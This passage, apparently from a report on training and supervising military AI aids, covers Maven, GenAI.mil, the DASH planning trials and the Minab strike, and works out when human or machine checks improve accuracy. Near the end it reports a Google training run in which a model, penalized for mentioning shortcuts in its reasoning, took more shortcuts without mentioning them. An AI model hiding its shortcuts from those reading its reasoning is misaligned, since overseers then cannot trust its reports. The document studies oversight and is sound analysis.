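Testers could find the changed cases by running the old and new software on the same recorded tracks. Suppose the labels differ on 60 tracks out of 10,000, and the new software is right on 45 of them and wrong on 15. Instructors would start with the 15 new errors, then use the other 45 to show crews where they no longer need to overrule the system. This would take much less time than testing crews on everything again. But recordings contain only past conditions, so the short test should also include a few invented cases.

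A commander would then have to decide when to switch to the new software. In the earlier example, keeping the old software until crews had trained would let through one error per 1,000 tracks instead of 2.9. If the update also allowed Patriot to stop a missile it could not stop before, waiting could cause more deaths than it prevented. In that case, the commander might install the update at once, put the most experienced crews on watch and, when time allowed, require a second source of evidence for the kinds of track whose labels had changed.

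## Preparing units that use machine learning and language models

A Patriot crew has to pass gunnery tests before it deploys, but anyone at the Pentagon can start using the department's AI chat service by logging in. American forces are also giving soldiers Maven, software that can flag possible targets, and testing AI tools that draft battle plans. Few users of these tools fire a weapon themselves, but they can pass an error on to someone who does, so they need some of the same preparation as a missile crew.

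### A chatbot for everyone

The chat service GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a language model. Such a program learns from vast amounts of text and writes by predicting what should come next. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using GenAI.mil immediately. Users see a reminder to double-check its answers, and people unfamiliar with AI can take online training.

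The training is free and, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), is "designed to build confidence in using AI." (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) More confidence would help people who avoid the tool, but it could harm those who know a little about AI if Horowitz and Kahn are right that they tend to rely on it too much.

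By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using the service and 50,000 had signed up for training, with more on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That is one sign-up for every 30 users, though some people will have learned elsewhere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, compared the risks to those of a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the department also has rules for. Unlike a browser, though, the service can write a user's report, and Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that takes five hours with AI instead of 200. A user could spend some of the time saved checking the draft, but would first have to know what to check.

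Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a live session at an Air Force base in July 2026. Attendees practiced wording their requests and learned about model behavior and agents, which are assistants that a user sets up for one narrow task. Instructors told attendees they remained accountable for verifying the tools' output. One suggested agent would answer questions about uniforms from the official instruction so that every squadron got the same answer, though if it misread the instruction, the error would reach every squadron.

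The department later added ChatGPT and Grok, with free training for each. Lopez points out in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion." This is useful when the models make different mistakes. But all three probably learned from much of the same public text, and a user may give them the same faulty document. Their agreement would then be weak confirmation, like the matching reports from Patriot batteries before the F/A-18 was lost.

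Officials mostly describe this training as a way to get more people to use the service. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, called training "the key" to adoption at a MeriTalk event in July.

### Officers who build AI tools

The Army is also training its own AI specialists. Officers in its new 49B specialty will take graduate-level courses and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports a February 2026 application deadline for the first group. Those selected were due to change specialty by October 1 and complete the transition the following year. It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted. The Army may later admit warrant officers.

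Patriot's warrant officers tend to know the system best, but they mostly maintain it. The new specialists could end up in a similar position, keeping the software running while less expert people judge its answers. The specialists could help those people by collecting examples of wrong answers from each unit and turning them into exercises.

*New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a shorter course for a larger group, a 48-hour elective for mid-career officers at Fort Leavenworth. Its first 130 students included chaplains and military police, and nearly two-thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. They learned how language models take in data and generate text, which one instructor compared to learning how a rifle works, and then built an agent for a problem in their next unit.

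The comparison works well for teaching because soldiers also learn what to do when a rifle malfunctions. But a jammed rifle is obvious to the person holding it, while a language model can malfunction by producing a well-written paragraph that is wrong. Students finished the course by presenting a working agent, which shows that they could build one, but testing whether they could tell when it had failed would take a different exercise.

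### Maven

Palantir's Maven combines drone imagery, video, maps and other data, and its algorithms can detect, track and flag targets. The Army decided to teach soldiers to use Maven before it had a standard course. The head of the Army's Maven training plan says in Stenson (2026), *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, that the system was reaching units so fast that soldiers needed training as soon as the Army could provide it.

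By June 2026, the Army had a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a six-hour course for operators and a 40-hour course for people who build applications in Maven. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) describes how instructors took the two longer courses to a support unit in Puerto Rico. Twelve soldiers trained from June 1 to 6, and the unit's exercise began the next day. The operator course focused on mapping and layers of data.

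Stenson's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a trial of the builder course for instructors from 11 Army training centers, which ended with a practical project. A longer course, still in development, will add a skill code to its graduates' records.

| Training | Audience | Length | Content | Final test or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | All staff | Live and on-demand sessions | Writing requests, building agents | None announced |
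| 49B specialty | Selected officers | Graduate-level, plus practical experience | Building and maintaining AI systems | None announced |
| AI Basics elective | Mid-career officers | 48 hours | How language models work, building agents | A working agent |
| Maven overview | Senior leaders | 2 hours | Overview of the system | None announced |
| Maven operator | Soldiers | 6 hours | Maps and data layers | None announced |
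| Maven builder | Selected soldiers and instructors | 40 hours | Organizing data, building applications | A practical project |

NATO uses its own version of Maven. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that selected staff at the center, which directs alliance exercises in Norway, trained on it in August 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army's JMRC creates world-class observer, coach/trainers* reports that the people who observe and coach visiting units at the Army's training area in Hohenfels, Germany, now learn Maven when they recertify. These two groups could improve supervision more than most operator courses do, because people who run exercises can include machine errors in the scenarios.

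More people will use Maven now that the Marine Corps has opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Some requirements may follow, since the Pentagon now treats AI as a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). A RAND report urges the Air Force to offer certificates that people can add to over time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). These certificates would be more useful if one part tested whether people catch errors.

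### The DASH trials

The best public evidence on how military staff work with AI planning aids comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week trials in Las Vegas, software teams build tools and air battle managers try them in simulated combat. A later trial, MASH, connected several tools.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
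| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Decide what actions are possible against an object or unit | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid answers, errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for 3 | Accuracy similar to people's; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
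| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and draft plans | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | Analysis still under way |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and then with them. Practice could explain some of the sevenfold improvement, but hardly all of it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the tools "required minimal training." That probably means they were easy to operate, but learning when to reject their answers could take much longer.

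Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the DASH 2 trials, told reporters that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In one kind of error, a tool chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for clouds, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch. Claude wanted people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

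The volume of plans makes them difficult to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and a person checking all 6,000 at one minute each would need 100 hours.

A planner needs only one good plan, though. Suppose the planner recognizes every valid plan on the list, mistakes 40 percent of the faulty ones for valid, and takes the first plan that looks sound. If 70 percent of the tool's plans are valid, the chosen plan will be faulty about 15 percent of the time. Training that cut the missed faults to 10 percent would lower this to 4 percent. If 97 percent of the tool's plans were valid, a planner without that training would choose a faulty one only about 1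 percent of the time, so a better tool can reduce errors more than better training can.

The 97 percent figure comes from DASH 3, which included British as well as American and Canadian operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that trust in the tools rose during the trial. One lieutenant, initially skeptical, came to see some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" to build on. That trust seems well judged, but the Air Force has not published how many faulty plans the operators caught.

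The comparison with people was also somewhat unfair because it set the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organizers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant had two years of training and no electronic warfare experience. People and machines got the same roughly 20 pages of background, but the winning company had reformatted all the data for its tool beforehand. None of the tools was ready for real operations.

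Still, junior staff also face unfamiliar problems in real wars. If they produce valid plans less than half the time, they may not be able to spot the 3 percent of the machine's plans that are wrong. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but only for someone who knows, for example, that clouds can block an infrared sensor.

Connecting the tools also creates more chances for error. If each of the three tools in a chain is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 91 percent of the time. An early error can also be hard to see by the end, because a good plan for attacking a misidentified object looks like any other good plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes the chain as a way for the Air Force to combine the best software from different companies. Operators would need to see each tool's output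 and practice tracing a strange plan back to the step that went wrong.

Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that later trials are moving toward problems with no perfect answer. These problems are more realistic, but they will make errors harder to count.

### What carries over from Patriot

Users of any aid need to know how it fails. An instructor could teach the lesson about clouds and infrared weapons in a few minutes, which would give planners a specific reason to check the forecast. Planners also need evidence the aid hasn't already used, and practice with errors nobody has warned them about.

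Nobody can give crews a complete list of the faults in an aid that uses machine learning. Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so they could have read them and worked out that a descending Tornado might fit. A machine-learning model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set in training, and no engineer can read those numbers and list every input that will mislead it, so testers have to try examples. If a model answers all 300 test questions correctly, it probably gets fewer than 1 percent of similar questions wrong, but the questions in the next war may be different.

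This difference from Patriot is one of degree, since radar interference produced false tracks that surprised Patriot's users about 20 years after the system entered service. But it means a course on an AI aid should treat the known faults as a sample of all the aid's faults and spend more time on checks that work for unknown ones. Users can ask how old the data is, whether the cited source supports the answer, and what fact would change the recommendation.

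Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, an instructor who tries it three times before class has a 51 percent chance of seeing only correct answers. A student who gets a wrong answer may ask again, get the right one and dismiss the first as a glitch. Instructors can avoid both problems by saving a faulty answer and giving the same copy to every student. They should also show a case where the model repeats the same mistake every time, so that students don't conclude that a consistent answer must be correct.

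Patriot shows a symbol, while a language model can also add a persuasive explanation. The model produces both its answer and its explanation by predicting plausible text, so the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. In the Army laboratory's research on transparency, people caught more wrong advice when they could see an agent's reasons, but those reasons were always accurate. A planner who reads that a weapon suits the weather should therefore check the forecast as well as judge whether the explanation makes sense.

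### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings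 and over-reliance on AI.

Maven's part in the strike is disputed. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Michael said that people develop target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps decide when to strike. He was describing the process in general, but his account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, that person may not have had the time and evidence to disagree with the software.

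The value of better training depends on which reported cause is right. If the intelligence was out of date, a user who checked the date of the imagery and asked for a new picture might have noticed the school. If people ignored warnings, a better Maven course would have helped less than practice in speaking up and being heard, as on the USS Gettysburg. If Maven used an old record to recommend the site, its agreement with that record was no reason to be more confident.

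Time may have mattered too. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Checking each one for ten minutes would have taken seven people working around the clock. That is a small staff for a war, and planners could have checked many targets in advance. But someone would have had to assign people to the job, which is a staffing decision that a training course can't make.

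Nobody has published what training the people involved in the Minab strike had received, so the strike can't yet be attributed to poor preparation. It is still a good reason to ask how Maven users learn to check the system's output.

### Use or supervision?

Current courses mostly teach people to use AI aids rather than supervise them. They tell users to verify outputs, and the elective at Fort Leavenworth explains how the models work, which should help people understand some of the errors. But where a course has a final task, students usually have to make something. Patriot crews before 2003 could likewise pass their evaluations without questioning the system.

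*Course Syllabus — SL 1* (2026), an unofficial draft, shows what such a test might look like. It bears the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), which may never have adopted it. The draft outlines a one-day Maven course with six pass-or-fail tasks, such as filtering data, exporting a page and stating who may see it. Students have to find out when the data was last updated, a useful habit given the reports about Minab, but they don't have to decide whether it is too old to use. A 45-minute lesson covers the limits of AI output, but the draft says the exercise "tests interface use, not trusting the AI output."

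An operator course could test supervision in about an hour. Each student would get ten proposed targets, three of them faulty. One might rest on an old image, another on two reports that copied the same source, and the third on an AI summary that left out a warning. Students would say which targets to hold back and what evidence would settle each case, and they would lose points for holding back sound targets. The instructor would change the faults for each class and not say in advance how many there were.

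## Keeping supervisors competent when the machine outperforms them

A planner who rejects an AI aid's sound target because it looks odd introduces an error. When the aid is poor, the mistakes a supervisor catches easily outweigh such errors. As the aid improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct recommendations to reject wrongly, so a supervisor whose skill stays the same can go from improving the results to making them worse.

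### When a check improves accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases the aid gets right. The supervisor corrects a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Together they are right in this share of cases:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

That is higher than *a* only if the supervisor corrects more answers than he or she spoils, which requires:

h ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

An aid that is right 90 percent of the time gives nine right answers for every error, so the supervisor has to be more than nine times as likely to override an error as a right answer. The last two columns of the table show the limit on *f* for supervisors who correct 50 or 80 percent of the errors.

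| Aid's accuracy | h ÷ f must exceed | Limit on f if h is 50% | Limit on f if h is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 97% | 32 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

People can easily meet the standard in the first row. In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, participants with the fullest display rejected 81 percent of the wrong recommendations and 11 percent of the right ones, a ratio of about 7. These rejections greatly improved accuracy because the agent was right on only five missions out of eight. At the same rejection rates, participants would have lowered the accuracy of an agent that was right more than 88 percent of the time.

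The imaginary "more discerning" soldier from the earlier training example does worse by this measure. That soldier caught eight of the 10 wrong labels in 1,000 but also rejected 69 right ones. If every rejection were final, accuracy would fall from 99 percent to about 93 percent. With the same ability to tell right labels from wrong (a d′ of 2.3), the soldier would do best by rejecting only labels that were almost certainly wrong. The soldier would then catch about two of the 10 errors and reject about one right label. Accuracy would be 99.1 percent, only a tenth of a percentage point higher than if the soldier accepted every label.

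The formula counts an error as corrected only if the supervisor's own answer is right, so replacing one faulty battle plan with another does not count. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, people working without the tools produced valid plans 48 percent of the time. A planner who spotted 80 percent of a tool's faulty plans and wrote valid replacements for 48 percent of those would have an *h* of only 38 percent.

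Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but some cost far more than others. If letting one of the aid's errors through costs *k* times as much as overriding a right answer, the condition becomes:

h ÷ f > a ÷ [(1 − a) × k]

The discerning soldier's ratio is about 11, so with an aid that is 99 percent accurate, the check is worth having if *k* is above roughly 9. On a quiet night, when rejecting a label may require only a question to battalion, *k* is probably much higher than that. During a mass missile attack *k* might be below 1, and the same soldier using the same software could then do more harm than good by checking.

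### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, reports that combinations were most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

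Giving people the final say tends to lower accuracy when they are worse at the task than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes a case from the analysis in which an AI alone identified fake reviews with 73 percent accuracy. By the formula above, people lower the accuracy of such an AI when they are less than 2.7 times as likely to override its wrong answers as its right ones.

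Beating the better of the person and the machine is a demanding standard, since a pair can do better than the person alone and still fall short of it. It is the right standard if the military could let the machine work alone, but not if law or policy forbids that. The average also covers many different tasks, and people who have information the AI lacks, as Mercado's participants did, may do better than the average suggests.

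AI already far outperforms people in some expert work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares a diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians who could use reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

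If one of those physicians supervised the system on 100 of the hard cases, and the physician's errors were unrelated to the system's, the physician would know the right answer in about six of the 17 cases the system got wrong. But the physician would also have a wrong answer in about 53 of the 83 cases the system got right. Even a physician who insisted on all six right answers would improve the results only by giving way in at least 48 of those 53 cases. The task would probably be harder in practice, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be difficult for people too.

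This comparison makes physicians look weaker than they might be in a hospital. According to Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study was planned. Still, the system led by 47 points, so specialists could do much better than generalists and still trail it. An air defense unit could face the same problem if its least experienced soldiers had to check its best software.

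### Pilots who rarely fly without automation

A supervisor may also have to take over when the aid breaks down or an enemy jams it, and by then may have lost the skills to do so. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with all the automatic flight controls off, but the group had kept most of its skill at reading instruments and handling the controls.

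The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in early training, but none still practiced it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height on the chart, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the approach.

The researchers then disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and made some instruments give false readings. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off. Noticing an odd reading and working out what to do about it are evidently separate skills, and a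 Patriot crew needs both.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them otherwise. That is plausible, but inattentive people may make more mistakes on any task. The researchers also had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

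These pilots had at least learned to navigate by hand. A young Patriot operator may never have classified a track without first seeing the software's label, and so may have no manual skill for refresher training to restore.

### Doctors after exposure to AI

Medicine allows a more direct test, because hospitals can record how well doctors do before and after they get an AI aid. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers who use a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on some days.

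The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, but the difference from the original rate was not statistically significant after adjustment.

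There are other possible causes. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who said the doctors may have been tired or rushed because the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland suspended its cancer screening program during the study, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the two groups.

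Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least five millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
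|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors changed significantly, improving while they had the aid. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well without it afterward as they had at first. The result for experienced doctors offers limited reassurance, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

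Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss could be a temporary habit that fades once the aid is gone. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report some evidence against this in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). They studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could have hidden a loss.

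*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, so it is too early to say that AI aids generally make experts worse at working alone. Still, the evidence gives a military unit reason to measure its people's unaided performance before it introduces an aid, so that it has a baseline for later comparison.

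### Practice without the aid

The obvious remedy is to have people sometimes do the work themselves. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing thinking skills more often than handling skills, and they say there is good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off and to audit doctors' results with and without it separately. They did not test either proposal.

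Turning off a good aid during real work leads to more mistakes. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* covers 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. Among the first three patients of a doctor's day, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent with AI and 39.4 percent without it. If the AI caused that difference, doctors doing 100 practice examinations without it at that time of day would miss adenomas in about 10 patients that they would have found with it. From the fourth patient on, the rates were 39.9 percent with AI and 40.9 percent without. The researchers suspected that doctors had grown tired of the AI's alerts. If so, a hospital could schedule unaided practice for later in the day with little harm to patients.

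A missile battery can avoid this problem by practicing in a simulator with the labels hidden. One simulated battle a month, with a debrief, might take each crew 90 minutes. The scenarios would have to vary. The Boeing 747 pilots who said they practiced with puzzling instrument readings handled false readings no better than the other pilots did, and Casner and colleagues suspect this is because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

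Unaided practice mainly prepares people to work when the aid is unavailable. It does less to prepare them to supervise an aid that outperforms them. A physician who improved from 36 to 50 percent on the hard cases would still be wrong in most disagreements with a system that scored 83 percent.

### Examining a sample closely

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is a good way to train beginners, but it is inefficient as a routine check on a machine that outperforms them. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes over each plan, so a planner who worked out every plan first would lose nearly all the time the tool saved. The planner would also disagree with the tool in many cases where the tool was right.

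A unit could ask planners for an independent decision in one case in 20, which in DASH would add about a minute per plan on average. If the planner and the machine disagreed, the unit would send both answers to a more experienced person instead of automatically accepting the planner's. The unit would also learn from these cases whether the planners' own judgment was deteriorating.

An auditor who reviews decisions afterward has time and evidence the operator didn't have, and so can find the aid's mistakes without being faster or more talented than the aid. A flight record, for example, can show that a supposed missile was an airliner, even if nobody could have known that within a minute.

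The time an audit takes depends on how small a change in the error rate the unit wants to detect. If an aid normally gets 1 percent of cases wrong, a random sample of 300 should contain about three errors. If the unit investigated whenever it found seven or more, it would raise a false alarm in about 3 percent of audits and detect a tripling of the error rate about 80 percent of the time. At 10 minutes a case, each audit would take 50 hours.

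Audits suit draft plans, supply forecasts and image labels that people will use again, because correcting them still does some good. With weapons, an audit can't undo a launch, so it is useful mainly for deciding whether to trust the same software again.

### Supervising the conditions

People can also decide when and where the machine may act, instead of judging individual labels. An officer might allow automatic mode only against ballistic missiles, only while no friendly flights are due, and only if the identification equipment has passed a recent test. These decisions use information the machine may lack, and officers have time to make them before an attack begins.

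Suppose an aid labels tracks correctly 99.5 percent of the time in normal conditions and 80 percent of the time when radars interfere with each other. If 100 of 1,000 tracks appear during interference, the aid will mislabel about 25, including 20 of those 100. A slower procedure that used other sensors and was right 90 percent of the time would cut those 20 errors to 10. The supervisor would make one decision, to switch procedures, and leave the other 900 labels alone. But a supervisor who mistakenly used the slower procedure on the 900 normal tracks would get 90 errors instead of about five.

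The FAA's rerouting experiment supports this approach, and the Gettysburg shootdown shows what can happen when nobody monitors the conditions. The work of a colonoscopy also divides naturally this way. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors with a reliable aid could spend less attention on each image and more on making sure the camera covers the whole surface, including blind spots.

This kind of supervision needs experienced people, because they have to know how the system fails and what is happening around it. It also doesn't protect against errors that occur in apparently good conditions. An expert might anticipate radar interference but would have no such warning of a flaw that appeared only after the latest software update.

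### Using a second machine as a checker

A machine that checks another machine has to satisfy the same inequality as a person. Suppose the first machine is right 99 percent of the time, and the checker flags 90 percent of the first machine's errors and 1 percent of its right answers. The ratio of those two flag rates is 90, which is below 99, the ratio of the first machine's right answers to its errors, so reversing every flagged answer would slightly lower accuracy.

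The checker is much more useful if it sends the flagged cases to a person. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 19, of which nine would be wrong. Because the aid would be right in only about half of these cases, a person with ordinary skill could help. Someone who corrected 80 percent of the flagged errors and wrongly changed 20 percent of the flagged right answers would cut total errors from 10 to about five.

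These figures assume that the checker can catch errors from every cause. If half the errors came from faulty radar data that the checker also used, and it missed all of them, the total would fall only from 10 to about eight. A checker with its own sensor would cost more but be far more valuable.

AI researchers have tried a related arrangement, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help.

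In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat having the judge answer directly when the debaters knew something the judge did not. When the judge already had the same information, the advantage shrank and the results were mixed. Debate is therefore more likely to help a planner reviewing a long AI-written plan, since a second model could point to a line in a weather report that makes the plan unworkable, and the planner could look it up. It would be less practical before a launch, when few crews would have time for a debate.

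Supervisors of language models may also hope to catch mistakes by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google found that training can make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had.

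Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A military customer could unintentionally cause the same problem by marking down plans whose explanations mention doubts or omissions. If the developer trained on those marks, the next version might mention fewer doubts and omissions without making better plans. Human and machine checkers therefore need to compare a model's plan with outside evidence, and its account of the work with a record of what it did.

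### Removing the human check

If people make an aid's decisions worse, even after accounting for how serious each mistake is, the military could stop asking them to approve every decision. Auto-GCAS on the F-16 already acts without approval, and a crew facing dozens of ballistic missiles may have no time to do anything but agree. A nominal check can also give false reassurance. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that an expert who overrules an AI may later have to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem safer. An operator in that position might catch almost none of the system's errors but still be blamed for one.

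The argument for removing the check relies on an estimate of the aid's accuracy, and an enemy will try to make that estimate wrong. A supervisor who corrects half of the aid's errors and spoils 2 percent of its right answers would lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points if the aid were 99 percent accurate. If a new decoy reduced the aid's accuracy to 90 percent, the same supervisor would raise it by 3.2 points. Keeping the check all the time would be worthwhile only if the decoy affected about a third of the tracks or more, assuming that all mistakes are equally serious. It would be better to remove the check in familiar conditions and restore it when something changes, provided someone is watching for the change.

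Restoring the check could be difficult. Crews who had not judged a track for a year would be like the 747 pilots, who could still handle the controls but struggled to navigate. A commander who removes the check therefore has to keep paying for simulator practice and for enough experienced people to take the work back at short notice. That uses up part of the saving that made removal attractive.
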